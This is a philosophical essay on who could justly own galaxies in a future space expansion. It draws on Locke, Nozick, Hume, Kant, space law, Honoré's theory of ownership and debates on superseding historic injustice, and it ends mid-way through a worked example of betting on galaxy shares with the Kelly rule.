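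Even if a community does send someone to a galaxy, it is unclear how much of the galaxy that person's work would entitle it to own. Nozick imagines a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars, and asks whether he now owns the plot, the planet, or the whole uninhabited universe. Putting up a fence would presumably make someone the owner of only the fence and the ground directly beneath it. Nozick also asks why someone who mixes what he owns with what he doesn't own should gain the second thing rather than lose the first. If he pours his can of tomato juice into the sea and its molecules spread evenly through the water, he has probably wasted the juice rather than acquired the sea. A one-kilogram probe is a far smaller fraction of a galaxy than a can of juice is of the sea.

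Perhaps working on something gives a person title to it because work makes things more valuable. Locke thought that labour accounted for at least 90% of the value of useful products, and in most cases 99%. Nozick replies that this would entitle the worker only to the value she added, which may be less than the value of the whole object. Work can also reduce an object's value, as when someone sprays pink enamel on a nice piece of driftwood.

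Locke attributed most of the value of cultivated land to labour, but labour might account for very little of the value of a settled galaxy. *Space governance*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes probes that could copy themselves, much as an acorn uses earth and sunlight to grow into an oak that bears more acorns. If one such probe can settle a galaxy, people only have to build and launch it, and nearly all the value comes from matter and energy that were already there. The launchers could argue that this matter was worthless to everyone until their probe arrived, but the next probe to arrive would have made it just as useful.

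Someone who doubts the argument from labour can appeal to first possession alone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thinks that people join their labour to things only in a figurative sense. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he points out that a herdsman can come to possess a meadow just by letting his cattle graze on it. He thinks societies give property to the first possessor mainly because they dislike leaving ownership unsettled, which invites violence.

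Hume admits that nobody can say exactly what possession is or how far it extends. In his example, a man who lands on a small desert island acquires all of it. If the island is as large as Great Britain, he acquires only the part he occupies, although a large colony would count as owning all of it on landing. Hume attributes the difference to the imagination, which easily matches one man with a small island.

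Hume also retells an old story about two Greek colonies that heard of a deserted city. Each sent a messenger to claim it, and the two men raced for the gates. The slower one threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived. Hume says philosophers still argue about which colony owned the city, and he thinks the dispute has no answer. A race for galaxies could produce many similar disputes. For example, A's tiny probe might arrive a century before C's settlers and do nothing except broadcast that the galaxy belongs to A.

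Another of Hume's examples supports A's claim a little more. A hunter who has chased a hare until it is exhausted will think it unjust if somebody else rushes in and seizes it, but someone reaching for an apple has no complaint if a quicker person picks it first. Locke likewise says that people regard a hare as belonging to whoever is hunting it. If A's ships have been travelling towards a galaxy for two million years when C's faster ships overtake them, A looks more like the hunter than the person reaching for the apple. The comparison is imperfect because Hume explains the hunter's complaint by the work that stopped the hare from running away, and a galaxy does not have to be caught. A's claim would also come from the voyage, so A would have it even if it had never signed anything with B.

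Once A's people have settled somewhere, they plausibly have a right that C must respect, but it need not be full ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes a weaker right of use, which covers only what a person is doing with a thing and ends when she stops. She cannot sell the thing, and others may use it if they do not get in her way. Someone may walk through her orchard, provided that he does not damage the trees. Under such rights, C could mine stars at the far edge of a galaxy while A's people lived near the centre. The encyclopedia gives a practical reason to prefer full ownership, which is that visitors can follow a rule to keep off without finding out what the first user has planned. That is an advantage in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, but full ownership would give the first arrivals a great deal for the sake of simple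 rules.

### The proviso under two baselines

The Lockean proviso comes from Locke's requirement to leave enough and as good for others. Nozick first considers a strict reading, on which taking something is wrong if it leaves someone else with nothing to take. If unowned things eventually run out, this reading makes every taking wrong, including the first. Suppose Y takes the last unowned plot and leaves none for Z, so Y's taking was wrong. X, who took the plot before that, left Y with nothing that Y could rightly take, so X's taking was wrong too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier taking, back to the first. Civilisation can reach only a finite number of galaxies, so somebody will eventually take the last one. The strict reading rules out A and B's taking without this chain of reasoning, because they divide all 100 galaxies at once and leave C with none.

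Nozick avoids this result by adopting a weaker proviso. C can complain only if it is worse off because it can no longer freely use what it could have used before, not merely because nothing remains for it to acquire. Owners may make up for the loss by compensating C or through the general benefits of a productive economy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Nozick measures the loss in terms of welfare, so an owner can satisfy the proviso without leaving any stars for others.

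The result depends heavily on the baseline, the situation against which we compare the latecomers' welfare. Nozick says the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. Suppose a settler community reaches a galaxy first and claims all of it, and nine other communities of the same size arrive later. The galaxy yields 100 units of something they all want if the settler develops the whole of it. If nobody owned the galaxy and everyone could use it, they would get in one another's way, and each latecomer would get two units. If the ten had equal claims and each developed its own tenth after arriving, each latecomer would get eight.

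| Baseline | Due to each latecomer | Due to all nine | Most the settler may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the galaxy | 2 | 18 | 82 |
| Everyone has an equal claim | 8 | 72 | 28 |

Suppose the settler sells the others cheap energy, and each of them ends up with three units. If the baseline is that nobody owns the galaxy, the settler has done more than enough and may keep the remaining 73. If everyone has an equal claim, it still owes each latecomer five more units, or 45 in all, and keeps 28. The settler still gains by going first, because 28 is the eight units of an equal share plus the 20 that the galaxy gained from early development.

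Under the baseline without owners, the settler of a remote galaxy may owe others nothing. Nozick imagines someone who discovers a medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. He deprives nobody, because without him nobody would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that others would have found it, so Nozick suggests that his right to leave it to his heirs might be limited. On this reasoning, if a second fleet would have reached the galaxy 10,000 years later, the settler owes nothing for the first 10,000 years and may owe something after that. The settler never owes anything if the expansion of the universe would have put the galaxy beyond reach before anyone else could get there.

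An equal claim could also be much stronger than a right to a tenth of the value. All ten communities might own the galaxy jointly, so that none may take any part without the others' permission. Locke considered the objection that everybody has an equal title to the earth, so nobody may enclose land without the consent of all mankind. He answered that God commanded people to work the land and that their poverty forced them to. The first reason will not persuade everyone, and it is hard to see how poverty could force anyone to take a whole galaxy.

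Nozick has a better reply for the settler, which is that believers in common ownership must also explain how a group came to own anything and why its members have rights over a place that others lack. It would be odd if people on Earth jointly owned Andromeda just by being human, but the equal-claim baseline requires only that nobody starts with a better claim than anyone else to matter that nobody made. This modest assumption is more plausible the more a galaxy's value comes from its matter rather than from the settler's work. The proviso also continues to limit owners after acquisition, so the choice of baseline affects later disputes too.

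### Agreement among everyone

Before Locke, the usual view was that people had created private property by agreement. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645), like Locke, believed that God had given the world to everyone in common. In his account, each person could at first take what he needed and consume it, and others could not justly take it from him. This was a right to use things, like the right to a seat in a theatre, not ownership. When people wanted a more comfortable life, which required work, they introduced property, first in movable goods and later in land. They did so by agreement, either openly, by dividing things up, or tacitly, by letting each person keep what he had seized first. Grotius thought that once people no longer approved of living in common, everyone "ought to be supposed to have consented".

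The German philosopher Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694) gave agreement an even larger role. He thought that things were originally open for anyone to use, and that taking something placed no duty on anyone else. Because people are naturally equal, he argued, a bodily act such as picking up a fruit cannot by itself remove another person's right to it. Exclusive rights therefore require the agreement of the people they exclude.

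On this view, an agreement to divide the galaxies could create titles to them without anyone visiting them. But C would have to be a party to the agreement. The tacit consent to first seizure that Grotius describes would not help A either, because A has not seized the galaxy.

Locke objected that nobody could ever obtain everyone's consent. If the acorn gatherer had needed the permission of all mankind, he wrote, "Man had starved, notwithstanding the Plenty God had given him". Under the same rule, children would not be able to cut the meat their father had provided for them until he had assigned each of them a piece.

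Locke's objection largely fails against Grotius and Pufendorf, who both allowed hungry people to eat without anyone's agreement because they distinguished using a thing from owning it. Thomas Rutherforth made the same point against Locke in the eighteenth century, arguing that the gatherer can eat by exercising the common right while he waits for the rest of mankind to answer. The objection is weaker still when applied to galaxies, since no one will starve if A has to wait a century before taking Andromeda. It may even be easier to consult everyone now than it was in 1689, while humanity still lives on one planet and its members can talk to one another.

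But a worldwide vote would leave out nearly everyone the division affects, because most of the people who ever live may be born after the first ships leave. A few years before drafting the *Second Treatise*, Locke wrote in a notebook that nobody is born with more right than anyone else to anything in the world, so people must either enjoy things in common or settle their rights by compact. On this view, each new child has the same original claim as the people who signed the compact, but has not agreed to it. Parents can give up their own claims, but it is hard to see why they may also give up their children's.

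Someone could answer that many of these people will exist only because A settled the galaxies it did. A woman born in one of them can hardly complain that the settlement made her worse off, since she would never have existed without it. This may satisfy Nozick's proviso if the baseline is a galaxy without owners. But it does not show that she agreed to anything or answer a complaint that she received less than an equal share.

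Supposed consent, of the kind Grotius described, is more promising. One can argue that later generations would have no good reason to reject a division that leaves something for them. But this argument depends mostly on the fairness of the terms, so C would have nearly as much reason to respect a fair division that nobody had signed.

### Public authority and settled rules

Immanuel Kant took up Pufendorf's doubt about whether one person can impose duties on everyone else. Someone who claims a field tells everyone else to keep off it, which they had no duty to do before. Kant thought a single person has no authority to do this to his equals. But he also thought it would be an affront to human agency if people could never make useful objects their own. He therefore held that people may take things before any state exists, but only provisionally.

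Provisional possession has some force, and Kant sometimes describes it as true acquisition. It becomes conclusive only under a civil constitution, a public legal order that settles who owns what on terms fair to everyone. Those who want to keep what they have taken must therefore be willing to enter such an order with the people they exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on this approach, urgent need can justify taking something at once, but society can still review and redistribute possessions later.

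Defenders of Locke reply that the first taker does not legislate for others. When a woman sits on a park bench, other visitors may not take her place, but they already had a duty not to push people off benches. Her sitting down only changes what that duty requires of them. This answers Kant well when the taker occupies a thing or has put work into it. It does not support A's claim to a galaxy that A has never visited, because A has neither occupied the galaxy nor worked on it.

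Kant's objection therefore applies to the 60/40 agreement almost as strongly as to a claim by A alone, because two communities together still lack authority over a third. The agreement could serve as a proposal to a public authority that also represented C. Until then, any possession under it would be provisional.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume traces property to a convention that leaves people in secure possession of what they have, without relying on a contract or an original authority. I notice that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone if you leave mine alone, and you notice the same. Nobody has to promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together by matching each other's strokes. The convention grows stronger as people learn from experience that breaking it leaves them worse off. It makes sense to speak of property,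 or of injustice in taking it, only once this convention is established.

The convention also depends on scarcity. Hume says people have no use for rules about who owns something when there is plenty for everyone, as with air and water. Whether galaxies are scarce depends on what people want from them. A hundred would be more than enough for people who want only homes, families and parties. But for someone who thinks that twice the resources are always twice as good, even the whole reachable universe is scarce, so a single community with this view could create a need for property rules.

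A Humean convention could give C a reason to respect A's galaxies even if C never signed an agreement. If all sides have come to leave one another's galaxies alone, C benefits from the arrangement and would lose by breaking it. This reason depends on C having something to protect. A community with no galaxies gains little from a rule that everyone keeps what they have, unless the alternative is a war it would lose.

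A convention may also be unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's story can begin with people fighting over resources until further fighting no longer benefits them, and then agreeing to stop. The resulting property rules keep the peace, but they could just as easily protect slaveholders. Hume's rules also normally start from what people already possess, and possessing a thing means having the power to use it. Nobody on Earth yet has that power over a galaxy millions of light years away, so A and B have no established possession for a convention to stabilise.

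### What present space law allows

Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The wording is not limited to the solar system. A country that has joined the treaty therefore cannot acquire a planet by landing on it or building there, although Hume's colonists would have acquired an island that way.

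Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers private owners. Some argue that it prohibits only "national" appropriation, so a company could own an asteroid even though its home country could not. Others point out that the treaty also makes states responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and requires states to authorise and supervise those activities. A company's title would be worth little unless a state protected it, and a state that kept everyone else off an asteroid on the company's behalf would arguably be appropriating it by "other means". Reading the ban to cover private owners fits its purpose better, since otherwise a government could evade it by chartering a company.

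The 1979 Moon Agreement is more explicit, barring private persons as well as states from owning the surface or resources still in place. People who favour private ownership argue that this ban would have been unnecessary if the earlier treaty had already settled the matter. But according to 80,000 Hours, the biggest space powers never joined the agreement, and in any case it applies only within the solar system.

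US law treats extracted materials differently from the celestial bodies they come from. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens and companies to possess, own, use and sell resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space. Congress added that the United States was not thereby claiming sovereignty over or ownership of any celestial body. Locke took a similar view of the sea, which he called a common of all mankind. He held that whoever catches a fish owns it, while the sea remains common.

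The distinction between the fish and the sea could disappear for galaxies. A community that takes apart every star in a galaxy and stores the fuel would own all the galaxy's useful matter without ever claiming the galaxy itself. Such a rule would reward whoever extracts fastest and leave savers like B with nothing. If A and B relied on it, their 60/40 division would protect only the material each had already removed.

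Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws on space resources. More than 40 countries have signed the US-led Artemis Accords, whose signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. China and Russia have a rival framework for their planned lunar base, and a United Nations working group on the subject is moving slowly, according to 80,000 Hours. None of these national laws or political declarations amends Article II. They show that some governments agree about mined material, but they don't provide a rule for awarding galaxies.

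The treaty may also weaken a Lockean claim. Locke accepted that nobody could enclose an English common without the consent of the other commoners, because the law of the land had kept it common by compact. If the treaty similarly keeps space common, even Locke's theory would require a settler from a treaty country to get the other parties' consent before claiming a planet. But the compact would bind only its members, and a country can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

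### Force against those who did not sign

Locke describes agreements much like the one between A and B. Kingdoms had made leagues in which each gave up its claim to land the other possessed, and so "settled a Property amongst themselves". Such an agreement settles property only between the parties to it. B has given up its claim to A's 60 galaxies, and A its claim to B's 40. If B sends settlers to one of the 60, A can object that B broke its word. But C gave up nothing, so it still has the claim it had before the agreement.

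C should not drive A's people out of the part of a galaxy they have settled, and this would be true even if A and B had never met. First use can bind people who signed nothing, but only for places that someone is using, and only if the user leaves or pays what the proviso requires, so it cannot reserve 60 galaxies in advance. An agreement among everyone could reserve them, but it would have to include C and everyone not yet born. A convention in Hume's sense could lead C to respect the division, but C would have little reason to do so unless it had galaxies of its own under the same rules.

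Kant's account comes closest to giving A what it wants. A public authority can bind people who never signed its founding document, as ordinary property law binds children and immigrants. To bind C legitimately, the authority would have to give C fair terms and probably reserve something for later generations, so A might not get all 60 galaxies. If the authority then confirmed A's share, C would have to respect A's title even to galaxies that nobody had visited. But the authority could review the division later if its terms proved unfair, and A could not stop the review by citing its earlier agreement with B.

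## When later findings can override a title

Suppose a public authority that also represents C confirms the division, so that A has title to 60 galaxies and B to 40. Long afterwards, someone learns something that would have changed the terms. Whether A keeps its galaxies depends on what they learned and on which rights came with the title.

### What a title contains

The standard list of an owner's rights comes from the 1961 essay "Ownership" by the Oxford lawyer A. M. Honoré. Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, describes him as internationally known for his work on the subject. Honoré listed eleven "incidents", or normal ingredients, of full ownership. An owner has the right to possess a thing, use it, manage how others use it and take the income from it. She also has the right to its capital, which means she may sell it, use it up or destroy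 it. She has security against anyone who wants to take it from her. She can leave it to her heirs, and her ownership has no end date. When a lease or other lesser interest in the thing runs out, the rights it covered return to her. The other two incidents are burdens. She may not use the thing to harm others, and a court may seize it to pay her debts.

People often have some of these incidents without the others.

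| What A might receive | Use | Exclude others | Sell | Keep for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lease for a billion years that A may sell on | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Galaxies that must stay in the community | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent right to mine alongside others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A share that follows somebody's credences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

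A share that changes with credences is like the lease, except that nobody knows when it will end. Anyone who buys a galaxy from A under such a rule also takes on the risk of the next reset.

*‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* restates Honoré's list in the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, as a mixture of rights, privileges, powers and immunities. A's right to exclude C puts C under a duty to stay out. A's security is an immunity, which means nobody else has the power to end A's ownership. An entitlement theorist and a defender of patterns may both let A use, guard and sell its galaxies, but they disagree mainly about whether A should have this immunity.

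Honoré accepted that a state may sometimes take property for particular purposes if it pays compensation, but he thought a general power to take it, even with compensation, would be fatal to ownership as we know it. Resetting shares by credence requires a general power to take galaxies without compensation, so by his standard A would not own its 60. This doesn't refute the defender of patterns, because she can give up the word "ownership" without changing her view of who should hold what. Philosophers also disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* notes.

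### Promises and property

The agreement might also have given A no property, only B's promise to stay out of 60 galaxies. Unlike a property right, which binds everyone, that promise would bind only B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boxing match. Each person has a right against everybody not to be struck on the nose. A boxer who agrees to a fight gives up that right only to her opponent, so the referee still may not hit her.

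The difference matters when an agreement turns out to be defective. If B discovers that A lied, B may no longer have to keep its promise, but C's position does not change. If A's title depended on the agreement and the agreement is void, anyone may enter A's galaxies. Nobody owned them before the signing, so they do not automatically go to B, and C might get there first. B would therefore do better to ask for a correction than to have the whole agreement declared void.

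A promise about property also does not bind a new owner. Suppose A promises to give B ten galaxies if a later finding favours B, and then sells those galaxies to D. D made no promise, so B can demand compensation from A but can recover the galaxies only if the condition was part of the title A sold.

### Barren galaxies, lies and mistakes

Suppose probes find that 30 of B's 40 galaxies have hardly any fuel left. When A and B signed, both knew that nobody had surveyed the region closely. An entitlement theorist would leave the division alone, because B knowingly took a gamble and would have owed A nothing if its galaxies had turned out to be unusually rich.

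A defender of patterns has to decide what the pattern measures. If it measures the number of galaxies, B still has 40 and the 60/40 division holds. If it measures usable resources, B should have 28 of the 70 useful galaxies, so A has to hand over 18. Most people who want a 60/40 division presumably care about usable resources, but then every new survey would be a reason to move galaxies.

The entitlement theorist's answer changes if A knew about the barren galaxies and told B they were full of young stars. The entitlement theory rules out gains by fraud, so A owes rectification. Nozick thought rectification should rely on the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, using an average over the possibilities if necessary. Suppose that if B had known the truth, it would have had a 50 percent chance of holding out for 28 useful galaxies, a 30 percent chance of settling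 for 20, and a 20 percent chance of getting 35 from an arbitrator. The weighted average is 27. B has ten useful galaxies, so A owes it 17 more.

Those probabilities are guesses, and they become less reliable with time. *Against Supersession* (2015), which criticises the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reports his argument that nobody can know where the victims of a past injustice would now be, because what would have happened without it can't be verified. B could support its estimate with its negotiators' notes a week after the signing, but after a million years the estimate would be little better than an invention.

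A defender of patterns can avoid the guesswork by giving B 28 useful galaxies whether or not A lied. But if a liar who gets caught keeps the same 42 as an honest party, it loses nothing by lying. To deter fraud, the defender would have to add a penalty, which would leave A with less than its share under the pattern.

Galaxies that A has since sold are harder to recover. English and American law generally let an innocent buyer keep goods that the seller obtained by fraud, if nobody had cancelled the original deal before the sale. This protection generally does not extend to stolen goods. A similar rule for galaxies would protect innocent buyers and leave A to compensate B.

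In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that a seller could refuse to hand over a cow because both sides had mistakenly believed she was barren. She was pregnant, and worth about ten times the price. An entitlement theorist could adopt a similar rule. If A and B both relied on a map showing 100 equally rich galaxies, they agreed to divide something that did not exist, and B may ask for new terms unless they knew the map was guesswork, in which case B accepted the risk.

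### A division that was unjust from the start

If someone later proves that A got its 60 galaxies by threatening B, an entitlement theorist must reopen the division, as he would for fraud. It is less obvious what he should do if everyone acted in good faith on a moral view that turns out to be false.

Suppose A and B divided the galaxies by population, counting 60 million citizens in A and 40 million in B. B also had 20 million slaves, whom neither side counted. Nobody at the signing thought this omission mattered. Including the slaves would have given A 50 galaxies, B's citizens about 33 and the slaves about 17. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's account of Nozick, people's basic rights exist before any institution or contract, so B's sincere belief in slavery was no defence. The slaves lost their wages and any chance to claim a galaxy for themselves. Their descendants have a claim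 to rectification, partly against B, even though counting everyone would have given B's territory a larger share. An entitlement theorist cannot dismiss this claim, though he need not accept the figure of 17, which comes from the population rule.

A title is only as certain as the principles of acquisition behind it, so a discovery about rights can undermine a title that everyone considered secure. If philosophers one day showed that the first taker of a galaxy owes every latecomer an equal share of its natural value, many owners would turn out never to have owned as much as they thought.

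Other moral errors have no such effect. Perhaps B agreed to give A the larger share because both admired A's plan to fill its galaxies with temples, and later generations conclude that the temples are worthless. An entitlement theorist would still leave A its 60, because nobody stole anything or forced anyone to sign, and a gift made for a bad reason is still a gift. If A planned to create miserable beings to live in the temples, Honoré's ban on harmful use would apply, and A would lose the right to create them but keep the galaxies.

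A defender of patterned principles can correct both errors by adopting the right pattern and reallocating galaxies until the shares fit it. But if the principle depends only on present shares, B owes nothing more for slavery once the shares are right. The slaves' descendants might reasonably think that B still owes them something.

### When opinion turns against A

If nearly everyone outside A came to regard A's values as worthless, but nobody learned anything new about the galaxies or the signing, an entitlement theorist would see no reason to reopen the division. Nozick did not think recipients had to deserve what they received, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he would have opposed state interference with gay couples marrying. Most Americans disapproved of homosexuality when his book appeared in 1974, so a rule that reduced people's holdings whenever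 their neighbours disapproved of them would have taken property from gay people, whom many of those neighbours' children later came to accept.

Defenders of patterns would disagree about whether A's unpopularity matters. It does not if shares should follow need. If shares should follow the decision maker's credences, other people's opinions matter only as evidence, and their weight depends on how people came to hold them. Suppose her credence in theory A is 0.6, and she thinks that a careful person picks the true theory 60 percent of the time. Each independent verdict for theory B multiplies the odds in favour of theory B by 1.5. After five such verdicts, her credence in theory A is about 0.16, which leaves A with about 16 galaxies. If four of the five people merely repeated the fifth person's opinion, she has heard only one independent verdict, and A should keep 50. B could therefore gain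 more than 30 galaxies by making one opinion look like five independent ones.

Even if the evidence is genuine, Lloyd's dead-hand argument supports changing only her own plans, not taking galaxies from A's people.

### The last water hole

Nozick limits titles when other people are in desperate need. Under his Lockean proviso, nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies to someone who owned one of many water holes until the others dried up, even though the drought was not his fault. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser. People also may not get around the proviso by taking one water hole and buying all the others, because every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso on its first acquisition.

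Nozick denies that need overrides the owner's right in these cases. When a right is overridden, its holder is still owed something. For example, someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard owes the owner for the door. The owner of the last water hole has no such claim, because his title never included a right to keep dying people from the water.

If C's people flee their dying stars and reach one of A's galaxies without enough fuel to leave, A must let them stay and may not charge them a ruinous price. Under Nozick's weak proviso, newcomers who only want a galaxy of their own have no claim to one. A defender of equal shares per person would give them much more. If A and B received 60 and 40 because of their populations, and the newcomers are as numerous as B, this defender would change the shares to about 43 for A and 29 each for B and the newcomers.

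In a note to the same passage, Nozick says that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he took special precautions. Suppose B puts out its stars and stores the fuel, while A lets its own burn. Billions of years later, A's descendants arrive in desperate need, and B has the only fuel within reach. Without B's precautions, that fuel would have burned away too, so B has not made them worse off by owning it. Nozick compares the owner to a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. On this reasoning, B may turn A's descendants away to die, which many people will consider a good reason to reject it. Under a principle of need, B would have to share, though savers would again have to make up for what others had used.

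Nozick expected the proviso to matter only in catastrophes and believed that a free market would not violate it in practice. But over billions of years, stars burn out and galaxies can run short of fuel, so the owners of cosmic resources would eventually face something like the drought.

### How far titles depend on circumstances

In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) gives circumstances a much larger role, developing an argument from his 1992 article "Superseding Historic Injustice". He imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own water hole. While there is enough for everyone, each group may keep the others away from its water. Then all but one of the water holes in the east dry up, and the group that holds the remaining one must share its water and perhaps ration its own use.

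In another version, a neighbouring group forces its way to that water hole out of greed before the drought, while refusing to share its own. This is unjust. Once the drought comes, the intruders need the water as much as anyone, and they are entitled to stay and drink. Waldron says that circumstances have superseded the injustice, meaning that the intruders' use of the water has become just, though they may still owe compensation for the original invasion.

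Waldron developed the argument with his native New Zealand in mind. In the nineteenth century the British Crown acquired 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe, for just over £14,750, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. He does not dispute that the Crown acted unjustly. But the country's population is now about 20 times what it was in 1840, and farms, roads and cities have changed what the land can provide. He finds it incredible that justice now requires anything like what it required then. Time alone does not change what justice requires, and some changes in circumstances can make an old injustice worse.

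An entitlement theorist can reply that the water hole cases involve survival, which Nozick's proviso already covers, and do not show that a title lapses when the distribution becomes unequal or unpopular. Waldron argues that if circumstances affect whether an acquisition is just, they must also affect whether it remains just to keep others out. But a will's validity depends on the circumstances of its signing and does not lapse when those circumstances change. Waldron therefore needs the further claim that owners must always be able to justify their holdings to everyone else. The shadow of the proviso commits Nozick only to a minimal version of that claim.

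The disagreement is therefore partly about degree. In the notes to a 2022 reply to his critics, Waldron says that the extent of supersession can vary. Honoré's list suggests how. A might lose the right to exclude refugees from a galaxy but keep the right to charge them an affordable rent, or to get the galaxy back if they find somewhere else to live.

Some critics accept that circumstances can change who should hold a thing, but deny that this cancels what is owed for taking it. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, imagines three groups of interstellar explorers who crash-land on a small planet with three bundles of resources, each enough for one group to flourish. One group takes part of a neighbour's bundle. Generations later, the takers' original bundle disappears, and both groups can only subsist on what remains. Harrison accepts that the victims may no longer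 be able to demand restitution, the return of what they lost, because this would kill innocent people. But they may still have a claim to reparation, which could include an apology as well as payment.

Harrison bases reparation on the injury that a wrongful act causes. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, objects that injury is hard to establish after many generations, because the victims' descendants, like people born in a galaxy that A settled, may owe their existence to the act they complain of. Lambrecht thinks a claim to redress should rest on being wronged, whether or not any injury follows. For example, a man who breaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed wrongs her even if she never finds out. This account does not settle how much redress anyone is due, so descendants with a valid claim could be owed anything from an apology to ten galaxies.

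Waldron's view also gives aggressors an incentive to seize things and wait. He replies that people should stop and reverse a fresh injustice at once, whatever might justify it later. Once circumstances have changed, he thinks people should do what justice now requires, because refusing in order to deter others would be like hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes.

That reply is less reassuring when the property is galaxies. If B seizes a remote one, A may not hear of it for millions of years. By then the settlers' descendants may have nowhere else to go, and A will have had no chance to reverse the seizure soon after it happened. Waldron also notes that his reply treats the demands of justice as fixed, rather than as rules we may adjust to get a better system. People drafting an agreement about galaxies are choosing rules, so they can reasonably consider what those rules would encourage.

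### Finality or revision

The main argument for finality is that owners need to plan. Pound, in *Pound on the Philosophy of Law (Property)*, says that people in a civilised society must be able to assume that they may control what they have discovered, made or acquired. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in each thousand years that A will lose a particular galaxy because of a new finding. A project there that takes 200,000 years has about a 13 percent chance of finishing before A loses the galaxy. A would probably choose quicker projects, or burn the galaxy's fuel while it could.

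Finality also removes a reason to fight over opinion. If shares follow the decision maker's credences, A might spend five galaxies on persuading her and B might spend five on persuading her back, leaving her credences where they started and ten galaxies gone. Under secure titles, neither side would gain galaxies by winning the argument, so both could admit doubts without losing any. But the fight may just happen earlier, because if people's views on the day of signing will fix the shares for ever, both sides have even more reason to manipulate those views beforehand.

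The case for revision is that people have often been wrong about morality. If Europe's rulers had divided the galaxies in 1700, they would have done so when most of them accepted slavery and thought women should have no part in government. Our own generation has probably made a comparable mistake. But revision helps only if later judges are wiser than earlier ones, and a change of opinion can replace a true view with a false one. That is a reason to reopen a title more readily for fraud or a proven violation of someone's rights than for a change in what people admire.

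An entitlement theorist can add that owners can still learn after they receive their titles. If A's people discover that their temples are worthless, they can build something better without anyone taking their galaxies away. This answer is reasonable when owners' mistakes harm only themselves, but it works badly when owners profit from them. Decades of argument against slavery persuaded few planters in Britain's colonies to free their slaves, and Parliament ended slavery by law in 1833. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. An entitlement theorist need not defend those owners, because nobody can justly own another person. He can leave violations of rights to rectification and rely on owners to correct their other mistakes.

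Owners differ in how well they can learn from later findings and act on them. The trustees of a foundation that exists to build temples may be legally unable to build anything else, however much they learn. People who care most about keeping their values might also arrange for their descendants never to question them. An owner who learns too late cannot restore stars that have already been burned, although a reset at that point would not restore them either.

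The number of owners also matters. Suppose every owner who starts out wrong has an even chance of eventually seeing the mistake. If one community owns all 60 galaxies, there is a 50 percent chance that none of them ever serves a better purpose. If 60 communities own one each and think independently, about 30 will probably change course. The reply that owners can learn therefore defends many small titles better than one very large one. An authority that can reset all 100 galaxies poses a similar risk, because if someone persuades it of something false, it can impose that mistake on every owner.

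## Agreements that contain their own rule for revision

When A and B sign an agreement, they can include a rule for changing their shares later. Applying that rule enforces their titles rather than overriding them. The simplest case is a bet. If A stakes ten galaxies and loses, B may take them because A had made its title to them depend on the result. An entitlement theorist who thinks people can justly win money by gambling should accept this, and someone who favors revision gets shares that respond to new findings.

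### A bet about life on other worlds

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.2 probability that probes will find life in the nearest thousand star systems by a set date, and B thinks the probability is 0.6. They trade tickets that each entitle the holder to one galaxy if the probes find life by then, and to nothing otherwise. A ticket is worth 0.6 of a galaxy to B and only 0.2 to A, so B wants to buy and A wants to sell.

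How many tickets they trade depends on their attitude to risk. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that everyone follows the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a gambler stakes the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. If she staked her whole fortune on every favourable bet, she would almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, and if she always bet a dollar, she would get rich very slowly. Following the rule is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 galaxies to 20 is as good as going from 40 to 80, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

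Let *m* be the price of a ticket, in galaxies. A party with a holding *h* can trade tickets so that it will hold *x* if the event occurs and *y* if it does not. A galaxy held only if the event occurs costs *m*, and one held only if it does not occur costs 1 − *m*, so *mx* + (1 − *m*)*y* = *h*. If the party gives the event probability *p*, it wants to maximize *p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log *y*. The best plan spends the fraction *p* of its holding on the case where the event occurs and the rest on the other case, so *x* = *ph*/*m* and *y* = (1 − *p*)*h*/(1 − *m*).

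The price *m* must make the two parties' planned holdings add up to all 100 galaxies, counted here as 1. If the probes find life, A plans to hold 0.2 × 0.6/*m* and B plans to hold 0.6 × 0.4/*m*. These add up to 1 only if *m* is 0.36, so A gets 0.12/0.36, or one third, and B gets two thirds. If the probes find nothing, the galaxies are divided in proportion to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B, so A gets three quarters and B gets one quarter.

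| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies at the signing | 60 | 40 |
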